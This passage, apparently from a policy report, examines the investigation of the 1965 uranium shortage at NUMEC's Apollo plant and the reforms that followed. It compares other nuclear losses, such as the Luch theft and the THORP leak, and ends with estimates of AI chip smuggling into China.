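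Gilinsky seems to have become more certain over time. Smith recalled him saying in 1977 that the CIA's briefing had described suspicious events but "nothing definite", and that intelligence officials were divided. By 2014 he and Mattson were persuaded that Israel had stolen the uranium. In *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored*, Gilinsky goes further and puts the theft "in the beyond-a-reasonable-doubt category". The documents released since 1977 have strengthened his case, especially on the identity of the 1968 visitors and the reports of Portsmouth uranium, but they do not support that degree of certainty, because the measurement is still secret and no witness has been corroborated.

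Shapiro always denied that any uranium had been diverted. When FBI agents questioned him on 27 June 1977, he said that the chance of anyone successfully diverting it was minuscule and that he had never knowingly been in contact with foreign intelligence officers. The agents did not ask him about the Israeli officials he had met. In December 1978 he answered Udall's questions at length. His lawyers were present, but he was not under oath, and Mattson says his answers contained errors and inconsistencies. The Justice Department never charged him. He died on 16 July 2016, aged 96.

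## Why did the investigations not settle the matter, and what changed afterwards?

AEC inspectors measured the shortage at Apollo in April 1965. GAO later found that the FBI, which was responsible for investigating a possible diversion, did not focus on that question until May 1976. In the meantime the AEC studied the plant's process losses, the FBI studied Zalman Shapiro's contacts with Israel, and the CIA tried to work out where Israel might have got enriched uranium. No agency had both the authority to investigate a theft and all the information that pointed to one.

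### The AEC as owner, promoter and regulator

The AEC owned the missing uranium and licensed the company that lost it, and Congress expected the AEC to encourage private firms to enter the industry. A theft would have embarrassed the agency in each of these roles, and in the first year the agency also decided whether anyone should look for evidence of one.

The survey team that the AEC sent in November 1965 looked for process losses. Mattson writes that such an unexplained loss would normally lead to an inquiry into theft, but that there is no indication the AEC or the FBI looked for evidence of theft at the time. Robert Fri, the acting head of ERDA, gave Congress a different account in August 1977, testifying that the AEC had investigated immediately and questioned employees. The AEC's letters from the time fit Mattson's account better. When Seaborg told the Joint Committee in February 1966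 that an FBI inquiry was not warranted, he added that the AEC's Division of Inspection was still reviewing the survey report and had not decided whether to inquire further. The surveyors had come to measure uranium, so their report was unlikely to contain evidence of a crime.

The AEC had to decide whether to call in the FBI, and doing so would have hurt the agency. This conflict of roles does not show that the AEC hid a theft, since it told Congress about the loss and did not rule out diversion.

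*Response to Recommendation from the OIA/OGC Inquiry* (Smith, 1978), a staff paper for the NRC's commissioners, described a far smaller loss that the FBI did investigate. On Friday 26 January 1968 an inspector at the National Lead Company in New York received two fuel plates containing about 53 grams of uranium-235. He left them wrapped on his desk over the weekend, and on Monday they were gone. The package carried the plates' identification numbers and the inspector's name, so everyone knew exactly what was missing and roughly when it had disappeared. The FBI looked for a thief but found no suspects. At Apollo, where 94 kilograms were missing, nobody could identify the missing material or say in what year it had disappeared.

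### The FBI's inquiries of 1966 and 1968

On 15 June 1966 FBI agents interviewed Shapiro in Pittsburgh because the AEC had asked the bureau to find out whether he should have registered as the agent of a foreign government. He told them about ISORAD, NUMEC's joint company with the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission, but they did not ask him about the missing uranium. According to a summary that the FBI's director, Clarence Kelley, sent to the attorney general ten years later, the bureau learned of the loss after that inquiry and decided not to intervene "under the circumstances presented by AEC". If so, the agents may not have known about the loss when they interviewed Shapiro, although the AEC did.

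CIA director Richard Helms prompted the second inquiry on 2 April 1968, when he asked Attorney General Ramsey Clark for a discreet investigation of Shapiro to establish "the nature and extent of his relationship with the Government of Israel". The CIA deleted the twelve lines before this request, which may have given the reason for it. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover approved the inquiry but noted that he doubted it was wise to get involved. His agents tapped Shapiro's telephones without warrants and interviewed some NUMEC employees. In January 1969 the FBI's Pittsburgh office, which had found no concrete evidence of a diversion, warned Hoover that interviewing Shapiro would alert his associates to the FBI's interest.

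That February Hoover sent the AEC a 56-page report and asked what it would do about Shapiro's security clearances and NUMEC's classified contracts. AEC officials interviewed Shapiro informally in August and decided to take no further action. On 3 September Hoover told Helms that more investigation was very unlikely to produce stronger facts, and that the only effective remedy was to cut off Shapiro's access to sensitive information and material. He said the FBI was ending its active investigation because the AEC would not do this.

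The case later became a dispute over Shapiro's security clearance. He needed a higher one, and the AEC's commissioners disagreed with Attorney General John Mitchell over refusing it without due process. In 1971 Commissioner James Ramey ended the dispute by finding Shapiro a job at Westinghouse that required no clearance. This also removed the need for a hearing, at which the government would probably have had to show some of its evidence to Shapiro and his lawyers.

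### How the diversion question reached the FBI

James Conran, an engineer at the new NRC, revived the case. In the autumn of 1975 he complained to his superiors that ERDA would not let him see its information on NUMEC, which he thought he needed to judge whether the NRC's rules were strong enough. His complaints led the NRC's commissioners to ask for briefings, and in February 1976 Carl Duckett told them he believed Israel had the uranium. The NRC's chairman, William Anders, took the matter to the White House.

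On 22 April 1976 Attorney General Edward Levi wrote to President Ford that the FBI had never investigated a possible diversion, so the Justice Department could not say there was no evidence to support a criminal charge. He listed ten laws that someone might have broken, the last three of which covered being an accessory after the fact, concealing a felony and conspiracy. Mattson thinks these three referred to someone in the federal government. The FBI opened its investigation the next month.

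The FBI's investigation moved slowly. GAO found that almost two years later the FBI had still not contacted certain key individuals. The FBI continued interviewing people into 1980, and the Justice Department brought no charges. Mattson suggests that prosecutors could not have used the warrantless wiretaps at a trial and that the CIA did not want to reveal its sources. He thinks political and foreign policy considerations may also explain the decision. The released documents do not establish why no charges were brought.

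### What the CIA kept back

The CIA had no authority to investigate crimes in Pennsylvania, so it depended on the FBI to question people at the plant, but it did not tell the FBI everything it knew. In April 1977 Theodore Shackley advised the agency's deputy director, Enno Knoche, to stay away from a White House meeting on NUMEC, because the CIA's sources and its contradictory assessments might come up. Knoche went anyway. A talking paper Shackley had prepared for him warned that telling ERDA everything would release extremely sensitive information. The day after Shackley's advice, the CIA's general counsel, Anthony Lapham, questioned the decision not to share the intelligence with ERDA or the FBI, writing that ERDA's finding of no evidence was "difficult to square with our intelligence information".

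Duckett may have given a reason for the secrecy. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1978 internal inquiry, Gilinsky recalled Duckett saying that Helms had told the president about the case and that the president had told him not to inform other agencies. Another person at the briefing remembered that someone from the CIA, the FBI or the Justice Department had gone to President Johnson and been ordered to "lay off". Both are recollections of what Duckett said about conversations he may not have heard himself. Helms's letter to Clark in April 1968 also casts some doubt on them, because it asked for an FBI investigation while Johnson was still president.

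The CIA had good reasons to be careful about what it told the FBI, since evidence it passed on might have to come out in court. As a result, FBI agents looking for a crime did not have all the information that had made the CIA suspect one.

Officials without access to the intelligence relied on one another's conclusions. When ERDA briefed the NRC on 25 February 1976, it pointed out that the FBI had declined to investigate and that congressional auditors had reached the same conclusion as the AEC. But the FBI had declined on the basis of what the AEC told it, and the auditors had only written that they had no reason to question the AEC's view. Both positions therefore rested largely on the AEC's 1966 opinion.

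ERDA used similar reasoning to protect its files. In April 1977 one of its officials told an NRC task force, led by Roger Mattson, that a joint file on Apollo existed and that nobody at the NRC had seen it. He said the file was not relevant to Conran's concerns because other safeguards information contained no proof of diversion. The task force could not test that conclusion without the file.

### "No evidence" before Congress

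Duckett's briefing left no written record at the NRC. Kenneth Chapman, who headed the NRC's safeguards office, later discussed it with Carl Builder, the director of its safeguards division. Chapman recalled their reasoning that, from what they had heard, any diversion must have had the approval of very senior American officials, so it had no bearing on how the NRC should protect nuclear plants. A plant's guards cannot stop a removal that the government wants, but both men had found the briefing inconclusive, so it gave them little basis for ruling out an ordinary theft. Gilinsky said the commissioners took safeguards much more seriously after the briefing, especially the danger of theft by insiders. But they gave their staff no guidance on what to say in public, and officials kept saying there was no evidence of diversion.

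Lee Gossick, the NRC's executive director, had not attended the briefing. On 29 July 1977 Congressman Paul Tsongas asked him whether 94 kilograms was a significant amount. Gossick said that it was, and that the NRC had no evidence that anyone had stolen that much. He also said that he was not familiar with the circumstances at Apollo.

On 2 August the NRC's staff briefed Gilinsky and Richard Kennedy, then the only two commissioners, on a report of inventory differences that the agency was about to publish. The report said the NRC had no evidence that any significant amount "has ever been stolen or diverted". Gilinsky wanted to put "conclusive" before "evidence", but the report had already gone to the printer. The staff instead changed the press release to make clear that the report covered only the period since January 1968, which left the 1965 shortage outside the NRC's assurance.

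Six days later Gossick told a subcommittee led by John Dingell that the commissioners, with full knowledge of the briefing, had reaffirmed that there was no evidence of any diversion. He did not mention the 1968 limit. Fri told the same hearing that, on all the evidence he had seen, no diversion had occurred, although Shackley had briefed him on the CIA's information ten days before. But he said that inventory accounting "cannot prove the negative" unless it covers only countable parts.

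Gilinsky wrote to Dingell in December to correct the record. The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, then ordered an inquiry into Gossick's testimony. Its investigators interviewed 32 people but could not fully reconstruct the CIA briefing. Anders, who had left the agency, would not discuss the briefing's substance without written permission from the CIA, although the CIA had consented orally. The investigators concluded that Gossick's testimony of 8 August was incorrect but that he had not meant to deceive. They attributed much of his difficulty to the secrecy around the briefing and thought the phrase "no evidence" was ambiguous enough to mislead. The Department of Energy's *August 8, 1977 NUMEC-Related Congressional Hearing* (1979) describes a parallel inquiry by the department's inspector general into whether Fri and two colleagues had lied.

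By June 1978 the commissioners had changed their wording to say that there was no conclusive evidence that a significant diversion "either did or did not take place". Smith cited this position in his review of 51 thefts and other incidents that Conran had listed. He found that 44 involved rumours, attempted swindles, other kinds of material or less than three grams. Four of the remaining seven were unresolved, and two of those concerned the large inventory differences of the 1960s at Apollo and at a plant in Erwin, Tennessee, where Conran put the loss at 74 kilograms.

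### GAO's report of 1978

Four days after the August hearing, Dingell asked GAO to find out what the intelligence agencies knew about Apollo and how much they had told ERDA and the NRC. GAO finished its secret report, *Nuclear Diversion in the U.S.? 13 Years of Contradiction and Confusion*, on 18 December 1978.

GAO's auditors could not say whether a diversion had happened. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* quotes their complaint that the CIA and FBI had "continually denied" them documents, which made it impossible to check everything they were told, although the Department of Energy and the NRC had cooperated fully. FBI agents told the auditors that circumstantial information could lead someone to conclude there had been a diversion, but that they had no substantive proof. GAO found that every investigation had ended without a definitive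 answer, and it judged the government's efforts to resolve the matter "less than adequate". It also warned that a similar loss in future might not be investigated any better.

GAO's findings are stronger on how the investigations were conducted than on what happened to the uranium. GAO could establish from the agencies' dealings with one another that they had not worked together, but it had to rely largely on what officials chose to tell it about the CIA's evidence.

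In *Request for Information Relating to Report on Nuclear Diversion* (1979), a letter to Dingell, GAO called the FBI and CIA files "vital to a complete investigation". It disputed the agencies' right to withhold them, except for those on certain confidential spending, but could not compel the agencies to hand them over. GAO also explained that its report was classified, despite its earlier assurance to Dingell, because the agencies had refused to release their parts. John Stein, the acting head of the CIA's operations directorate, reported in *GAO Report on Alleged Nuclear Diversion*, a memorandum to the CIA's director, that the FBI and the Department of Energy would not declassify theirs. The CIA had prepared a censored version of its own part, but Stein recommended withholding that too. He feared that readers could combine it with press reports and a published congressional booklet to work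 out sensitive information. He also wanted to protect a "liaison equity", which in intelligence usually means a relationship with a foreign service. The public did not see the report until 2010.

### What the delay cost

By 1976 the Apollo plant had changed owners twice and processed HEU for another ten years. Any uranium stuck in the equipment in 1965 had mixed with later deposits, and NUMEC had sent much of its old scrap back to the AEC.

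Investigators in 1965 could have questioned the foremen, guards and drivers while their memories were fresh, and compared the plant's shipping papers with what its customers had received. They could not have recovered everything, because NUMEC's supervisors had destroyed many of the production records in early 1964, before the AEC knew that the plant was short.

In 1980 a former employee described to the FBI a night-time loading for Israel that would have taken place within weeks of the AEC's April inventory. If investigators had interviewed the loading dock's staff that spring, they could have looked for the shipping order, questioned the foreman and the driver he described, and asked the shipping line what it had carried. By 1980, his account was very difficult to confirm or disprove.

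Time limits on prosecution had also become an obstacle. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges for crimes that do not carry the death penalty, so the deadline for an ordinary theft in 1965 passed in 1970. After that, they could mainly pursue capital offences, which have no time limit, and any later effort to conceal the crime.

At the July 1977 hearing, Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, said the old accounts could not settle the question. Gossick had pointed out that the NRC also relied on physical security, but Cochran thought the security records were no more reliable than the accounts.

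### New offices and stricter rules

The AEC began to change its system without explaining the loss. An outside panel it had appointed, chaired by Ralph Lumb, reported in March 1967 and advised the AEC to plan for terrorists or criminals who might try to obtain nuclear material. The AEC's 1955 policy had largely left that danger to the criminal law.

The AEC set up new safeguards offices that year. In 1968 it moved responsibility for licensed plants from its general manager, who also oversaw production and contracts, to regulatory staff who reported directly to the commissioners. After that, the people who checked the companies' uranium no longer worked for the official who did business with those companies.

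In the early 1970s the emphasis moved from accounts to guards and barriers, especially after the attack on Israeli athletes at the 1972 Munich Olympics made officials more worried about armed groups. In November 1973 the AEC adopted rules that required companies with large amounts of HEU to take physical inventories every two months, which limited how long a loss could go unnoticed. The companies also had to have armed guards, barriers and alarms, and to search people leaving the areas where HEU was kept. Like the older security rules, though, the guards and searches were a weak defence against a manager who could authorise a shipment.

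The rules also depended on companies following them. Conran's list included a 1974 inspection at Apollo that found a vehicle gate open and unattended, along with other serious security violations. It also included the 1971 theft by a NUMEC employee of 50 pounds of depleted uranium, which the authorities recovered. Depleted uranium, the material left after enrichment, cannot fuel a bomb, but the theft showed that an employee could get material out of the plant.

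### The end of the AEC

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. In January 1975 the NRC took over the regulation of private companies, while ERDA took over the weapons plants, the laboratories and the development of nuclear power. This ended the formal conflict of roles, but the AEC's position on Apollo persisted. In March 1975 Anders proposed a letter telling a senator that the NRC's senior staff were "confident" that no significant diversion had occurred. An earlier draft had attributed that confidence to the NRC itself. The NRC also had little independent basis for a judgment, because ERDA kept the files on losses before 1968.

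After the hearings, Hendrie took a different approach, telling Congress in December 1977 that the NRC should assume that circumstances at Apollo would have allowed a diversion, and should write its rules accordingly. The NRC could then improve its safeguards without first settling what had happened in 1965. His staff had not fully adopted this approach. A month earlier, Gossick had told them to assume, when planning safeguards, that as far as the NRC knew, the intelligence agencies had no information about any actual theft or diversion.

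Another change came in August 1977, when the NRC published the inventory differences for its licensed plants from January 1968 to September 1976. The National Security Council had approved the release. Outsiders could now ask about a particular plant's losses without waiting for an agency to raise the matter. Before the release, Gilinsky warned in an internal memorandum that a small difference did not rule out theft.

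### What remained wrong

The new rules did not satisfy GAO. By 1978 it had issued several reports on safeguards, which found that the limits of measurement technology weakened accounting and that physical security needed to be tighter. In March 1980 GAO reported that safeguards at the government's own reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium and uranium from used fuel, could not ensure timely detection of a diversion. It concluded that the theft of enough material for a weapon could go unnoticed.

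Guards and barriers had problems too. In the autumn of 1978 and again a year later, GAO auditors visited five Defense Department sites that stored nuclear weapons, and they found many of the same security problems on the second visit. The department had known of significant vulnerabilities for seven years. The sites were outside the NRC's rules and met most of the minimum security requirements, but known problems persisted, a pattern similar to the one in the AEC's surveys of Apollo.

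There is limited evidence on whether the reforms reduced unexplained differences. The Department of Energy's figures imply that the shortage at Apollo grew by about 24 kilograms of uranium-235 a year up to 1968 and by about 8 a year afterwards. However, the earlier total probably includes known losses, and the later one may not. If about half of the earlier total had a known cause, as the AEC found for the period to 1965, the unexplained part grew by about 13 kilograms a year, and the fall to 8 is much smaller.

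Other changes could also explain it. The plant had new owners from 1967 and may have processed less HEU or done fewer of the dusty experimental jobs that NUMEC had taken on. New equipment tends to trap more uranium than old equipment. National figures are no easier to interpret, because the agencies revised their data before publishing it.

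## Has state ownership prevented losses elsewhere?

The US government owned the uranium at Apollo, but a private firm owned the plant and kept its books. State ownership of the plant might not have prevented the losses, because material also went astray at state-owned sites, including American weapons plants, a Russian nuclear institute and a British reprocessing plant. The US Defense Department has also lost track of spare parts for its F-35 fighter, even though these are separate objects that anyone can count.

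### American weapons plants

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium* (2001), a history not released until 2006, puts the country's total inventory difference for HEU from 1945 to September 1996 at 3.2 tonnes of uranium-235, or more than 120 significant quantities. Government sites account for 1,611 kilograms of this and private plants for 1,544.

| Site | Owner of the plant | Inventory difference (kg of uranium-235) |
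|---|---|---|
| Y-12, Tennessee | Government | 1,017 |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Government | 353 |
| Apollo, Pennsylvania | Private | 345 |
| Nuclear Fuel Services | Private | 325 |
| Rocky Flats, Colorado | Government | 308 |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Government | 116 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Government | −422 |

Savannah River had 422 kilograms more than its books implied. The department subtracts such gains from losses elsewhere. Without this subtraction, the government's total would be 2,048 kilograms. Gains are also a concern because someone could steal part of an unrecorded surplus without causing a shortage.

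Y-12, which made uranium parts for weapons, was short of about three times as much as Apollo, but it also handled more. The history gives no throughput for individual sites, so Y-12's loss rate can only be roughly compared with Apollo's. The AEC could not explain 0.64 percent of the uranium-235 that Apollo had received by 1965. At that rate, Y-12 would have been short of 1,017 kilograms, its actual shortage, if it had handled about 159 tonnes. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the country acquired 864 tonnes of uranium-235 in HEU over the period. Y-12 probably handled far more than a fifth of that, so its rate was probably lower than Apollo's.

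The national inventory difference is 0.37 percent of the uranium-235 acquired. It would be a smaller share of throughput, since much of the material passed through more than one plant. Apollo therefore seems to have done worse than the national average.

Government plants did worse with plutonium. In 1996 the U.S. Department of Energy reported an inventory difference of 2.8 tonnes, or 2.5 percent of all the plutonium the country had produced. Most of it was at two government sites, Hanford in Washington state and Rocky Flats. Some of this plutonium may never have existed, because operators first estimate how much a reactor has made, and the estimates can be wrong. The department's *Semi-Annual Report on Strategic Special Nuclear Material Inventory Differences* (1980) lists such errors among the usual causes of a difference.

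Crews emptying and closing buildings at Rocky Flats and Hanford later recovered 0.4 tonnes of the missing plutonium, or 50 significant quantities, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012). That reduced the difference to 2.4 tonnes. The department attributes another 0.8 tonnes to waste that Rocky Flats sent to Idaho in the mid-1950s and 1960s. The waste figure is weaker evidence against theft than the recovered plutonium, because it rests on estimates the department revised decades later, when it had a shortage to explain.

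State ownership helped in finding the plutonium here, because the government decided when to close its plants and how thoroughly to clean them, and much of the waste was still at its own sites. But it took decades to find the plutonium, so the search could not have stopped a thief.

Even at government-owned sites, contractors safeguarded and accounted for the material under the U.S. Department of Energy's direction, according to its Office of Inspector General's *Report on "Audit of Internal Controls over Special Nuclear Materials"* (1996). State ownership could also reduce outside scrutiny. The department's 1980 report left out Rocky Flats and Y-12 to protect weapons secrets, although the NRC had been publishing figures for private plants since 1977. The department said it had examined the secret figures just as closely and reached similar conclusions.

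The 1980 report shows that the form of the material made a large difference. The government owned the material at both the weapons assembly plant in Amarillo, Texas, and Los Alamos. Contractors at Amarillo held their HEU and plutonium as finished weapons parts and accounted for all of them. Staff at Los Alamos had to measure scrap and residues, and they had inventory differences to explain.

The figures for private plants do not show that private ownership was safer. Of their 1,544 kilograms, 995 date from before 1968, when the government still owned nearly all the HEU in those plants. The other 549 built up more slowly, over the next 28 years, but the government still owned most of the HEU at licensed plants in the mid-1970s, and the accounting rules had become stricter.

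### The theft at Luch

The state owned the uranium and the plant at the Luch institute in Podolsk, south of Moscow, and employed the staff. Between May and September 1992 an engineer there, Leonid Smirnov, stole 1,538 grams of uranium enriched to about 90 percent, roughly a twentieth of a significant quantity. Potter and Sokova (2002) call this the first theft in the former Soviet Union that mattered for the spread of nuclear weapons.

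Smirnov described how he stole the uranium in Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov*, a 1996 interview whose title gets his first name wrong. When his colleagues went out to smoke, he filled a small vial with 50 to 70 grams, wiped it clean and checked it with a Geiger counter. He carried it out in his bag and emptied it into a jar on his balcony. Nobody searched bags, and there were no radiation detectors at the exits.

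The accounts did not reveal the theft because Smirnov weighed and recorded the material himself. The plant also allowed for "irretrievable losses" of about 3 percent, to cover spills and residues. By working carefully, he lost less than the allowance and took some of the difference.

A worker who processes 10 kilograms and may write off 300 grams, but loses only 100, can steal the other 200. The inventory difference is still zero, as with any overstated waste entry, because the worker has recorded the stolen material as a known loss. A theft hidden among measurement errors would add to the inventory difference.

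Smirnov thought he could take about 1 percent a month of the uranium he processed. At that rate, he must have processed about 150 kilograms to collect what he did, and the allowance on that amount would have covered 4.6 kilograms. He stopped well short of that limit because he had reached his target of 1,200 grams, the amount stolen by thieves he had read about in a newspaper.

At Luch the allowance for losses was higher than the real loss, so the books balanced despite the theft. NUMEC assumed a smaller loss from its scrap than really occurred, which produced a shortage without any theft.

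CSIS's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider* suggests that a lower allowance might be appropriate, because even a few grams could be dangerous in the wrong hands. A lower allowance would have reduced what Smirnov could take, but any allowance above the real loss leaves room for theft. Someone else would also have had to measure the waste, so that he could not report 300 grams lost when the drain held 100. The paper also recommends requiring two people to be present whenever anyone handles HEU, which would have made it much harder for him to fill the vials.

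Police caught him by chance. Smirnov said he was at the station, on his way to Moscow with the uranium in lead-lined luggage, when he met some neighbours whom the police suspected of stealing batteries, and officers detained them all. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* gives a different version, in which the police suspected Smirnov himself of stealing equipment from Luch. He received three years' probation. According to Smirnov, the institute did not know what to do with the recovered uranium because it could not add it back to its totals.

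Smirnov knew of no earlier thefts in the decades that the state had owned the uranium. He said that nobody at the plant had thought of stealing it while wages were stable, and that he panicked when prices rose much faster than his pay in 1992. The uranium still belonged to a state, but an employee now had a reason to steal it. The plant had relied on its workers' loyalty and the difficulty of selling uranium, and had few other defences.

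### The leak at THORP

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP), at Sellafield in north-west England, dissolved used reactor fuel in nitric acid to recover the uranium and plutonium. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, a government agency, owned the plant, and British Nuclear Group ran it under contract, according to Greenpeace UK's *Interim Review* (2006). The agency had taken over in April 2005 from BNFL, which was also state-owned. Some of the fuel came from customers in Japan and Europe, so the state may not have owned all the material in the plant.

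The dissolved fuel passed through a centrifuge into an accountancy tank, where staff measured it. The tank hung inside a sealed, heavily shielded cell and swayed when the plant stirred its contents. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*, this movement probably cracked the pipe leading into the tank. The leak began before August 2004, and the pipe broke completely in January 2005. On 20 April 2005 a camera inspection found the liquid on the floor of the cell. Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* puts the amount at 83,000 litres, containing 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kilograms of plutonium. The plutonium amounted to 20 significant quantities, and nobody had noticed the leak for at least eight months.

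The accounts did reveal the problem, but late. The liquid escaped just before the tank where staff would have measured it, so they could not find the loss by comparing what entered the tank with what left it. They had to compare the plant's output with the amount that should have been in the fuel. World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence* reports that such calculations showed a mismatch in April 2005, which led to the discovery. A small mismatch early in the leak would have been hard to tell from ordinary measurement error, and the leak sped up only in January.

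Staff should have found the leak without the accounts. The plant's safety case, the document explaining why it was safe to run, assumed that they would detect any leak and recover the liquid within a few days, according to Human Factors 101's *THORP (Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant)*. But government inspectors found failings in the leak-detection equipment. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) says that operators made the leak worse by failing to monitor the plant's instruments. Warnings were of little use because people did not expect THORP to leak, an attitude that the operator's own inquiry described as part of a "new plant" culture, as Modern Power Systems reported.

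A theft would have left the same shortage in the accounts, but at THORP the liquid was still inside a shielded cell that was too radioactive for anyone to enter. Apollo had no such cell for investigators to check.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive prosecuted the operator, alleging that it had breached three conditions of the site's licence. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a court fined the company £500,000, and the inspectors' report listed 55 recommendations and actions. The regulator's power to prosecute came from the licence, not from ownership. It could use that power against a state-owned company partly because it did not run the plant.

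### F-35 spare parts

The countries that fly the F-35 share a pool of spare parts, from bolts and tyres to whole engines. The US Defense Department owns the parts, and two contractors, Lockheed Martin and Pratt & Whitney, manage them at more than 50 sites around the world. The department had not originally planned to own them, but in 2012 the programme's steering board declared that the US government held title to any part not installed on an aircraft. The department made no plan to track these parts.

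GAO's *F-35 Program* (2023) reports that one of the contractors lost more than a million parts, worth over $85 million, between May 2018 and October 2022. The contractor reported about 60,000 of them, worth about $19 million, to the programme office, but did not report the other 940,000 or so, worth more than $66 million. The office had reviewed less than 2 percent of all the losses to decide what had gone wrong and who should pay.

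The total of a million sounds worse than it is, because the average part was worth about $85 and the military counts damaged and destroyed parts as lost. A few losses were much more serious, including 34 actuator doors worth over $3.2 million and 14 batteries worth over $2.1 million, all from the last quarter of 2019. GAO could not calculate a loss rate because nobody knew how many parts were in the pool. The true losses may be higher, since the figures came from incomplete lists kept by the contractor, a subcontractor and the programme office.

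These parts could be counted, and the contractor could say which doors it had lost and in which quarter, but the department that owned them had no record of its own. It had spent about $12 million on an inventory but still did not know how many parts it had, where they were or what they cost. Without an independent list, it could not check the contractor's figures or find losses that the contractor had missed. GAO warned that the department did not know whether losses were accidental or deliberate. The AEC did not know this at Apollo either, but there the uranium was a powder that had to be measured.

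The records were missing partly because officials and contractors had disagreed since 2015 about whether parts that the government had accepted and left with a contractor counted as "government-furnished property". Contractors must report losses of such property through a central system. The contractor with the million losses said that the parts did not qualify, so it kept its own spreadsheets and reported losses from time to time. The local office of the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees military contracts, agreed, so it left most of the parts out of its checks on that contractor's controls.

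The other contractor accepted that the parts qualified. It reported every loss in the central system, with a plan to prevent a repeat, and the agency reviewed each one. The government owned the parts in both cases, but only one contractor accepted a duty to report. GAO did not collect figures on the second contractor's losses, so we cannot tell from its report whether better reporting also reduced them.

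Title could also change without a sale. When a mechanic in Australia fits a spare tyre, Australia owns it, and when the tyre comes off, the US Defense Department owns it again. Nearly 300 worn tyres were waiting in Australia for the department's instructions when GAO did its review. An owner can rely on title only if it records each change, and the department had no system that did so.

The department agreed to all four of GAO's recommendations, which included bringing every part under a contract and creating a process for reporting losses.

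### The owner's records and the losses nobody reports

In all of these cases the owner depended on records made by the people who held the material, and at Luch the thief wrote those records. Owners did better when someone could check the records against other evidence, such as what was found when a building was cleaned out, a comparison of input with output, or a second party's review of each loss. Ownership gave them the right to make these checks, but they did not always use it.

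These examples are not a fair sample of state-owned stores, because people rarely write reports about stores where nothing has gone missing. The cumulative HEU difference was only 1 kilogram each at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, two American government weapons laboratories that few people would choose as case studies.

Successful thefts are also missing from the record. Smirnov would probably have left no trace in Luch's books if he had sold his uranium. A Russian article based on a prosecutor's review, which PBS published in English, counted about ten criminal cases of nuclear theft over four years, but these were only the thefts that the authorities discovered. Official lists can be even shorter. Bellona (2002), a Norwegian environmental group, pointed out that Yuri Vishnevsky, then Russia's chief nuclear regulator, had named thefts linked to two fuel factories that year, while databases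 at Stanford University and the Monterey Institute listed dozens of incidents. By then, according to the Stanford researchers, police around the world had seized about 40 kilograms of uranium and plutonium from Russia since 1991. The seizures show that state-owned material left Russian plants, but not how much was never found.

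## How are AI chips tracked now, and how many are smuggled?

The US government has no full list of the AI chips that have gone abroad, so it cannot check records against chips the way the AEC could check NUMEC's books, however poor, against the uranium at Apollo.

### From the factory to the data centre

Suppose Nvidia sells a chip that ends up in a data centre in Malaysia. TSMC, which makes the silicon, and the packaging firm both record what they deliver. Nvidia gives the chip a serial number and records which server maker buys it. The server maker normally becomes its legal owner.

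The server maker builds the chip into a server, often with seven others, and records which parts went into which machine. It then sells the server to the data centre's operator or to a distributor, which resells it. Each seller knows its own customer but has to ask where the server will go after that. The operator ends up owning the server but may keep it in another firm's building.

The Bureau of Industry and Security sees only part of this. When a sale needs a licence, the exporter's application names the buyer and the destination, but until 19 November 2026 a sale to an ordinary Malaysian buyer generally did not need one. A server shipped straight from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia did not pass through American customs either, although US export rules applied to the chips inside it. The bureau now requires licences and monthly reports, which record where the supplier sent the chip. An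 operator that resells the server illegally will not apply for a licence, so the bureau's records will still place the chip in Malaysia.

No public body therefore has a register of every controlled chip with its current owner and location. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) urged the bureau to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership. They wrote that American chip firms often do not know where their chips end up, partly because of the law. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges only for a wilful violation. The bureau can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew of a violation, but is reportedly reluctant to do so, so a company has little reason to question its customers more than the law requires.

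### The estimate of 140,000 chips

Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Their probabilistic model extrapolated from reported cases and allowed for the possibility that some reports were false.

Much of the evidence came from journalists. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips, and another arranged a $103 million order. Singapore's authorities arrested three people whom they suspected of diverting AI servers worth $390 million. Most of the Chinese sellers who spoke to reporters said they worked with several distributors and used shell companies abroad. They hid shipments by relabelling them as tea or toys.

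The researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per listing of separate cards. The listings implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The researchers called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers may have advertised the same stock, and sellers can advertise chips they do not have.

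An H100 found in China is better evidence of smuggling than an older chip, because Nvidia launched the H100 after the export controls began. Chinese companies could have stockpiled the earlier A100 before then. Finding an H100 in China is therefore a sign of diversion in itself, much as finding uranium enriched to 97.7 percent near Dimona would be.

At the price of the $120 million order, 140,000 chips would have cost about $7 billion. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the computing power China acquired in 2024 for training AI models, with a range of 1 to 40 percent. Their median estimate for running finished models was 6 percent, with a range of 1 to 30 percent. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

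The paper's range begins at 10,000 chips, which is inconsistent with its claim that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000. In October 2023 the same researchers estimated a 50 percent chance that smugglers would smuggle more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024 if they made a concerted effort. They later raised their median to 11 times that number because of new press reports and other indirect evidence. Nobody had counted the chips in China in the meantime.

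Prices give a little independent support for the view that smuggling was common. According to the collected reports, smuggled chips cost not much more than chips bought legally in the United States, and buyers waited weeks rather than months. If the authorities had been seizing many shipments, smugglers would have had to charge more to cover their losses. But we cannot tell from low prices whether the number of smuggled chips was 50,000 or 300,000.

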